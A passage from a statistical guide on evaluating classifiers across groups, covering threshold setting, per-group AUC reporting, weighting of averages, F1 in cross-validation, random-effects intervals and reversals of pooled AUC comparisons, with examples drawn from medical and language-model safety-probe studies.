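If a tester sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of some negatives' scores and then measures the false positive rate on the same negatives, the rate will be about 5% for any classifier, including one that gives random scores. The rates of 4.2% to 5.1% in the vision-language study were measured this way, as Zhang, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. They show that the threshold was reset correctly, but they don't estimate the false positive rate on future cases. In another test, on new photographs from the same benchmark, the researchers set the threshold on separate cases and got false positive rates between 2.2% and 6.7%.

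Alpman and Altun avoided the problem by repeatedly splitting 250 safe XSTest prompts at random, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The false positive rate on the second half was close to 5%. They point out that this would also happen with any score, because both halves come from the same source. A false positive rate that matches its target shows that the local sample was suitable, but only the detection rate shows how well the classifier works.

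The number of local negatives determines how close the true false positive rate is likely to be to the target. In the table below, the tester chooses a threshold that exactly 5% of the local negatives exceed. With 100 negatives, this is the sixth-highest score. The last column gives the range that contains the true rate 95% of the time, if the local negatives are a random sample of those the classifier will face.

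| Local negatives | Number above the threshold | True false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1% to 25% |
| 100 | 5 | 2% to 11% |
| 400 | 20 | 3% to 8% |

Twenty negatives are far too few to show that the false-positive rate is near 5%, though they can reveal a large shift. The detection rate is also uncertain. With 50 positives and a true detection rate of 50%, its 95% interval extends about 14 percentage points either way.

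### Comparing classifiers at the same false positive rate

After setting thresholds locally, Alpman and Altun compared two kinds of adapted probe at 5% false positives. The probe based on the difference between class averages detected 81.1% of unsafe prompts, while the one based on logistic regression detected 50.7%. Their AUCs were much closer, at about 0.97 and 0.90. Probes trained directly on the new model detected 86.0%, so most of the better probe's ability had transferred.

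Comparing classifiers at their original thresholds can favor the one that ranks cases worse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained one classifier with complete negative examples and another with the passages removed from the negatives. In one test on new articles, the first classifier ranked cases better but had lower balanced accuracy at the original thresholds (0.799 compared with 0.829). In their main tests, the complete examples still gave a higher AUC after calibration on the same labelled cases (0.947 compared with 0.923 for one model), and moving a threshold can't remove that advantage.

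A predictor with a high AUC can still miss many cases at a strict threshold. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on artificial conversations to detect when a language model's response could have serious consequences. One type of probe had an average AUC above 0.95 on the development datasets, but on the test datasets their best probe detected only 43% of positive cases at a false positive rate of 1%. Even with an AUC of 0.95, the detection rate at that threshold would be only 50% if the scores of positive and negative cases followed bell curves of equal width. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using such probes as a first filter with a higher false positive rate, followed by a check that uses more compute.

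### When local labels are scarce

If positives are rare, a tester can set the threshold on unlabelled local cases by treating them all as negatives. In the bell-curve example with 2% positives, flagging the top 5% of all cases gives a false positive rate of 4.3%, close to the 5% target. With 20% positives, the false positive rate falls to 1% and the detection rate drops from 44% to 21%, so this shortcut is safe only when the tester knows that positives are rare. The tester also can't detect ranking collapse this way, because the classifier will flag 5% of cases however badly it ranks them.

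Someone with no local cases could choose a stricter threshold that keeps false positives below 5% in every training group. In the example, a threshold of 2.645 allows for an upward shift of 1 in the scores, but it cuts detection from 44% to 13% in groups whose scores haven't shifted. A much larger shift in the new group could still push false positives above 5%.

After a ranking collapse, the classifier needs new training data from the group, including positives. McKenzie and colleagues found that retraining with 32 local cases, half of them positive, improved the average AUC. Keeping what the probe had learned from artificial conversations worked better than training on local cases alone, even with 256 local cases. The researchers excluded conversations with ambiguous labels, so a tester who cannot exclude such conversations may need more than 32 cases. The retrained classifier gives different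 scores, so it also needs a new threshold, set on local negatives that were not used in retraining.

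## Reporting results by group and reading the pattern

The most useful report of a grouped cross-validation is a table with one row for each held-out group. Readers can calculate an average from such a table, but they can't recover the table from an average. Each row should give the number of cases, the base rate, the score and a 95% interval for the score. Here is an example with invented numbers:

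| Held-out group | Cases | Positives | Base rate | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.69 |
| Y | 400 | 200 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Z | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.85 |

The intervals come from a standard approximation for the uncertainty of an AUC. Group X has 20 times as many cases as group Z, but its AUC is hardly more certain because it has only 40 positives. The uncertainty depends mostly on the size of the rarer class, so reporting only the number of cases would be misleading.

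Debray and colleagues mention a common recommendation to test a predictor on at least 100 positives and 100 negatives, and warn that even larger samples can give imprecise results. With 100 of each, an AUC of 0.80 has an interval of about 0.74 to 0.86. Many studies are smaller. In a review of COVID-19 prediction models cited by Debray and colleagues, 79% of the published tests had fewer than 100 positives.

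The same rows can also hold each group's calibration intercept and slope, and both error rates at the threshold.

Published studies often leave out even the group sizes. Of the 50 multicenter studies that Wynants and colleagues reviewed, only nine gave the sample size of every center. In the ten studies where the largest and smallest centers could be compared, the largest typically had four times as many patients as the smallest, and in one study it had 34 times as many.

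### Which average answers which question

After the table, a single summary is helpful, but it depends on the weights. For groups X, Y and Z, five common choices give averages from 0.65 to 0.86:

| Weight of each group | Average AUC | What the average describes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 0.65 | The AUC in the group of a randomly chosen case |
| Number of positive-negative pairs | 0.70 | The chance of ranking a random within-group pair correctly |
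| Equal | 0.75 | The AUC in a randomly chosen group |
| Number of positives | 0.83 | The chance that a random positive outranks a random negative from its own group |
| 1 / (standard error)² | 0.86 | The AUC that all groups share, if they share one |

Equal weights suit someone who wants to use the predictor in one new group and regards the tested groups as examples of what it could be like. Weighting by cases suits a company that already serves all the groups and wants to know how well the predictor ranks for its average user. Weighting by pairs gives the within-group part of the pooled AUC, so it is the right choice for finding out where a pooled AUC comes from. It strongly favors large groups, because a group with twice as many cases and the same base rate has four times as many pairs.

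The last row uses inverse-variance weights, which make the combined estimate as precise as possible (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*). They work less well for AUCs, because a high AUC tends to have a small standard error and so gets a large weight. In the example, group Y gets 82% of the weight and raises the average to 0.86.

This also happened when van Klaveren and colleagues tested a model of death after brain injury in 35 European hospitals. Their averages ranged from 0.75 with equal weights to 0.84 with inverse-variance weights. The latter was high partly because one hospital had an unusually small standard error for its few patients. Other weights also gave individual hospitals a lot of influence, since one hospital had 494 of the 2,081 patients and another had 107 of the 553 deaths.

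The choice of weights can also change a comparison between methods. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) tests several ways of prompting language models on patients with 11 kinds of cancer. It averages each method's AUC with equal weights but combines the differences between methods with inverse-variance weights, and notes that the two results can disagree. A tester should choose the weights before seeing the results and state them in the report.

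### Groups with one outcome and very small groups

A group with only one outcome has no AUC. Forman and Scholz warn that some software then stops with an error, while other software silently skips the group or gives it a zero. A zero is wrong because it is the score for a perfectly reversed ranking. Skipping is acceptable if the report gives the number of groups and cases missing from the average. In Fomin's collection of prompt datasets, for example, the average covers only six of the 17 held-out groups.

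The skipped groups still belong in the table, since other measures work for them. A tester can report the false positive rate for an all-negative group and the detection rate for an all-positive one, and can compare either group's average prediction with its actual share of positives, which is 0% or 100%. The calibration intercept can't be estimated for these groups, because no finite correction makes the predictions add up to exactly zero or the number of cases.

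An AUC can be computed for a very small group, but it is extremely noisy. With one positive, four negatives and no tied scores, the AUC can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If the true value is 0.80, the standard error is about 0.3. Averaging over a hundred such groups reduces the standard error to about 0.03, so the average can be informative even when no individual value is.

Inverse-variance weights fail here because a tiny group that the predictor happens to rank perfectly has an estimated standard error of zero and would get infinite weight.

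*The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* proposes another way to estimate the AUC in small groups. It fits the calibration intercept and slope of all groups in one model, which pulls the estimates for small groups toward the average. It then calculates the AUC implied by each group's intercept and slope. In simulations where the slope varied between groups, this estimate was somewhat biased but less variable than the ordinary AUC, and usually closer to the true value. However, it can make a small group where the ranking really failed look more normal than it is.

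### When pooling is right

Pooling causes no trouble for a metric that is simply an average over cases. Examples are accuracy, the Brier score and log loss. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. If the groups have n₁, n₂, … cases and average losses L₁, L₂, …, then

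pooled loss = (n₁L₁ + n₂L₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

The average loss over all cases always equals the average of the group losses weighted by size, because each case has its own loss, whatever other cases are in the data. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) points out that an AUC has no value for a single case, because its definition requires a pair.

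Opposite intercept errors don't cancel in a pooled loss, because predictions that are too high in one hospital and too low in another increase the loss in both. However, a pooled loss doesn't show which groups the predictor did badly in, and its size depends on the base rate. A predictor that gives every case its group's base rate μ has a Brier score of μ(1 − μ), which is 0.02 in group X and 0.25 in groups Y and Z. A low Brier score in group X is therefore not by itself evidence of skill, and a tester needs to compare each group's loss with the loss from predicting that group's base rate for every case.

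A pooled AUC is the right measure when someone will rank cases from all the groups in a single list by their unadjusted scores. The test should have the same mix of groups as the list, and the scores should come from a single fitted predictor, because the different models in cross-validation can add offsets that the final predictor won't have. To get such scores, a tester can hold out several groups at once and score them all with one model trained on the rest.

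### F1: add up the counts

F1 is neither an average over cases nor an average over pairs. Forman and Scholz compared three ways to calculate it in cross-validation. Their first example is a text classifier tested on 1,504 documents in four folds, with only 15 positives in total:

| Fold | True positives | False positives | Missed positives | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
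| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 24% | 100% | 38% |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 38% | 75% | 50% |

Adding up the counts gives 14 true positives, 19 false positives and one missed positive, so F1 is 28/(28 + 19 + 1) = 58%. Averaging the four F1 scores gives 69%. Averaging precision and the detection rate first, then computing F1 from those two averages, gives 73%.

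A simulation compared the methods on a classifier with a true F1 of 80%, repeating the test a million times with 1,000 cases in ten folds. Only the F1 computed from counts summed across the folds was almost unbiased.

A calculation confirms this for data with 1% positives. Each of the ten folds has 100 cases, one of them positive. The classifier finds that positive 80% of the time and produces 0.2 false positives per fold on average. If it misses the positive, the fold's F1 is 0. If it finds the positive, F1 is 1 with no false positives, 0.67 with one and lower with more, averaging 0.94. The expected F1 of a fold is therefore 0.8 × 0.94 = 0.75, below the true value of 0.80. Leaving out folds where the classifier flags nothing raises the result to 0.90. Summing the counts over the ten folds before computing F1 gives 0.80, with an error of about 0.001.

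The bias can affect which classifier scores best in a comparison. Averaging F1 over folds penalizes a classifier that occasionally flags nothing in a fold, so it favors classifiers that produce more false positives.

For AUC, Forman and Scholz recommend the opposite procedure, calculating it in each fold and then averaging. In the example where the merged AUC was 0.80, the four folds had AUCs of 0.96, 0.91, 0.94 and 0.87, which average 0.92. Forman and Scholz give the same advice for other ranking measures, such as the precision among the 20 highest-scoring cases.

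Their advice about F1 applies to random folds, where the tester wants one F1 for a single population. When the folds are whole groups, the summed counts describe all the cases together, and a group with many positives can dominate the result. Printing the counts for every group is better because readers can then see where the errors occurred and add up the counts themselves.

### How certain is the average?

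Many papers give the standard deviation of scores across folds after a ± sign. Baygin and colleagues caution that this number describes how much the folds differ and isn't automatically an uncertainty interval, because overlapping training data make the fold scores correlated.

Ignoring the dependence between folds is very common. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined 210 studies from leading journals that used fold scores to test whether one model was better than another, and 97% of them treated the folds as independent. In simulations with ten folds, such tests found a nonexistent difference 19% of the time on average, instead of the intended 5%. Repeating the cross-validation with new shuffles raised this rate, which approached 100% as the number of repeats grew.

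Suppose each fold score has a variance of σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance that the tester sees among the K folds is then only σ²(1 − ρ) on average, while the variance of their mean is

σ² × [(1 − ρ)/K + ρ]

With ten folds and a correlation of just 0.1, the usual standard error is about 69% of what it should be. One round of ordinary cross-validation can't fix this because it doesn't provide enough information to estimate σ² and ρ separately. Zeng and colleagues propose a procedure that repeatedly splits the data into halves to produce pairs of independent results, which a tester can use to estimate both.

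Folds that are whole groups also share training data, so the intervals in the next part may be somewhat too narrow as well.

### An interval for the next group

A random-effects summary is the usual way to get an interval for a new group, not just for the average. It assumes that each group has its own true AUC and that these values follow a bell curve. It estimates the curve's center and its standard deviation, τ. Unlike I², τ is in the same units as the AUC.

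A random-effects average weights each group by 1/(τ² + its squared standard error), where τ² is the variance between groups' true scores. If the groups differ a lot, τ² is the larger term and the weights are nearly equal. Across the 35 hospitals that van Klaveren and colleagues studied, the random-effects average was 0.77, close to the equally weighted average of 0.75.

The 95% interval for a new group is

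estimate ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, usually with k − 2 degrees of freedom for k groups. t is larger than the familiar 1.96 because τ is estimated.

Suppose five held-out groups have AUCs of 0.74, 0.77, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.86, each with a standard error of 0.03, which is about what a group with 100 positives and 100 negatives would give.

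1. The average is 0.80, and the variance of the five AUCs is 0.00225.
2. Chance alone would produce a variance of 0.03² = 0.0009. The rest is the estimate of τ², which is 0.00135, so τ is 0.037.
3. The squared standard error of the average is 0.00225/5 = 0.00045.
4. The square root of 0.00135 + 0.00045 is 0.042.
5. With three degrees of freedom, t is 3.18. The interval is 0.80 ± 0.135, or 0.66 to 0.94.

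The 95% confidence interval for the average, using four degrees of freedom, is only 0.74 to 0.86.

The small number of groups causes much of the width. This table keeps τ and the standard errors the same and changes only how many groups there are:

| Groups | t | Interval for a new group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.71 | 0.80 ± 0.58 |
| 5 | 3.18 | 0.80 ± 0.14 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 0.80 ± 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.10 | 0.80 ± 0.08 |
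| Unlimited | 1.96 | 0.80 ± 0.07 |

With three groups, the interval runs from 0.22 to above 1, so it rules out almost nothing. Collecting more cases from the same groups hardly narrows the interval. With five groups, even unlimited cases in each would shrink it only from ±0.135 to ±0.128.

A report should state how it calculated the interval, because the details matter when there are few groups. Cochrane's *Introduction to new random effects methods in RevMan*, a guide to software for combining medical studies, gives k − 1 degrees of freedom for t. In the example, using k − 1 narrows the interval to 0.68–0.92.

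The interval also depends on the scale used to calculate it. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, simulated sets of 1,000 studies with 500,000 patients each to see how a model's true performance varies between studies. The calibration intercepts and slopes usually followed a bell curve, but the AUCs were often skewed. They recommend converting each AUC to log-odds, calculating the interval on that scale and converting it back, which also keeps the interval below 1. For the five-group example, this gives 0.64 to 0.90. But in van Klaveren and colleagues' hospitals, the original scale fitted the data better and gave 0.60 to 0.95, compared with 0.58 to 0.89 on the log-odds scale. Five groups are too few to tell which scale fits better.

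All these intervals assume that the next group comes from the same population of groups as the ones tested. Snell and colleagues call such a group a "new but similar study". The intervals don't apply to a move from specialist centers to general hospitals, like the one Wynants and colleagues simulated. If a known characteristic, such as hospital type, explains some of the variation in AUC between groups, van Klaveren and colleagues recommend including it in the model of that variation.

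They also applied their brain-injury model to 21 Asian hospitals. The average AUC there was 0.75, well inside the European interval of 0.60 to 0.95. This only weakly supports the interval, which is so wide that almost any useful model's AUC would fall inside it.

### Winning in every group and losing overall

If one method has a higher AUC than another in every group, its average AUC is also higher, as long as both averages use the same weights. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) show in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* that this doesn't hold for the pooled AUC.

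A simple case of their construction has two groups of equal size, each half positive. Method 1 scores negatives 4 and positives 5 in the first group, and negatives 8 and positives 9 in the second. Its AUC is 1.00 in each group. But it ranks everyone in the second group above everyone in the first, so it orders only half of the between-group positive-negative pairs correctly. Half of all positive-negative pairs are between groups, so the pooled AUC is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.75.

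Method 2 gives every negative a score of 0. It gives each positive a score of 1 with 85% probability and −1 otherwise. Its AUC is 0.85 both within each group and when the groups are pooled. Method 1's AUC is therefore 0.15 higher in each group but 0.10 lower when the groups are pooled.

Which method has the higher pooled AUC depends on the mix of groups. If one group makes up 90% of the cases, method 1's pooled AUC rises to 0.91, which is the higher score. Its score is lower only when the larger group has less than about 82% of the cases. The methods and groups are the same throughout, so a pooled comparison on a benchmark may not hold for users with a different mix.

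Checking two groups at a time isn't always enough. With three groups, method 1 can win in each group and in every mixture of two, but still lose when all three are equally common. For example, if its pooled AUC is at least 0.75 for any mixture of two groups but 0.67 for the equal mixture of three, a method that always gets 0.71 beats it only when all three are pooled.

Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11,019 answers by the language model Stable LM 2 12B to questions from four tasks, including general knowledge and school math. They compared 35 ways of scoring how likely an answer was to be wrong, which makes 595 pairs of methods. They used half the data to choose a winner in each pair and the other half to check the results. In the second half, the chosen method won within all four tasks in 239 pairs. In 66 of these, or 28%, it lost under some mix of the tasks.

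One of these comparisons was between the probability the model assigned to its whole answer and a measure of agreement among several sampled answers. The answer's probability scored higher on every task, by at least 0.014. Its pooled score was 0.080 higher when all tasks were equally common, but 0.079 lower under an unfavorable mix. Shifting about 17% of the cases between tasks was enough to make its pooled score 0.01 lower.

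The 28% doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers searched for the worst mixes. Many reversals also depended on how the researchers judged whether an answer was right. Of 62 reversals in the first half of the data, only 13 held up in the second half under all three ways of judging.

A second test found fewer problems. It compared methods of detecting an image classifier's errors on distorted photographs, with the distortions grouped into four families. In 15 of 18 comparisons, one method won in every family and stayed ahead under every mix of the families. When each of the 15 distortion types was treated as a separate group, one method won in every group in 14 comparisons. The winner stayed ahead under every mix in ten of these and lost under some mix in one, and three were undecided.

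The researchers could remove all 66 language-model reversals by replacing each score with its rank among the scores for the same task. Every task then has practically the same distribution of scores, so a method that wins within every task also wins under any mix of tasks. But the ranks no longer show that one task has more wrong answers than another. Ranking also requires a batch of cases from each new group, though the cases don't need labels.

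A report that includes a pooled AUC should therefore state the mix of groups behind it. If there are few groups, it can also give the AUC for each group's positives against every other group's negatives. Readers can combine these figures with the base rates to calculate the pooled AUC for their own mix.

### Four predictors on the same two groups

The earlier groups A and B, with 80 and 20 positives out of 100, can show how to read such results. Suppose four predictors give these scores:

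| Predictor | Pooled AUC | AUC in A | AUC in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only each group's level | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ranks well, but scores B above A | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ranks well, and scores A above B | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ranks B backwards, and scores A above B | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In the last three rows, the offset between the groups is larger than the spread of scores within them, so every case in one group scores above every case in the other. As before, scoring group A above group B orders 6,400 of the 10,000 positive-negative pairs correctly, regardless of how cases are ranked within each group.

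The predictor that uses only the level gets half of the points from the 3,200 within-group pairs, or 1,600, for a total of 8,000. The predictor that ranks B backwards gets 1,280 points in A and 320 in B, so it also has 1,600 within-group points and a total of 8,000. The two predictors have the same pooled and average AUC, and only the separate results for A and B distinguish them.

For the predictor with 0.5 in both groups, the tester should first look at the scores it gives to individual cases. If it gives every case in a group the same score, it provides no information about individual cases there. If the scores vary, training a new predictor on part of the group and testing it on the rest shows whether the features contain any signal there. The original predictor may still help someone choose between groups, but two groups are far too few to show that it would rank new ones correctly.

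A pooled AUC of 0.30 with 0.8 in each group means that the ranking within each group transferred but the offsets between groups are wrong. The tester needs to check whether cross-validation caused the wrong offsets, for example by repeating the test with the same base rate in every training set. If the pooled AUC rises to about 0.8 or more, the final predictor may not have the problem. If it stays low, the next step is to estimate the intercept in each group and correct it with local labels before anyone combines cases from both groups in one list.

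The predictor with a pooled AUC of 0.90 performs best, but the group-only baseline already gets 0.80 on these data. Within one hospital, the predictor's AUC should be about 0.8, not 0.9. The ranking seems sound in both groups, but calibration and the error rates at the intended threshold still need to be checked separately for A and B.

The predictor that scored 0.2 in group B almost certainly didn't do so by chance, since the 95% interval with 20 positives and 80 negatives is roughly 0.1 to 0.3. A likely cause is a mistake in the data, such as an outcome coded the other way round in B or a measurement recorded with the opposite sign. If the data are correct, some feature must be related to the outcome in opposite ways in the two groups. Fitting the predictor to each group separately and comparing the feature weights would show which one. Until the tester knows the reason, nobody should use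 the predictor in a third group, because these results don't show whether that group would be like A or like B.
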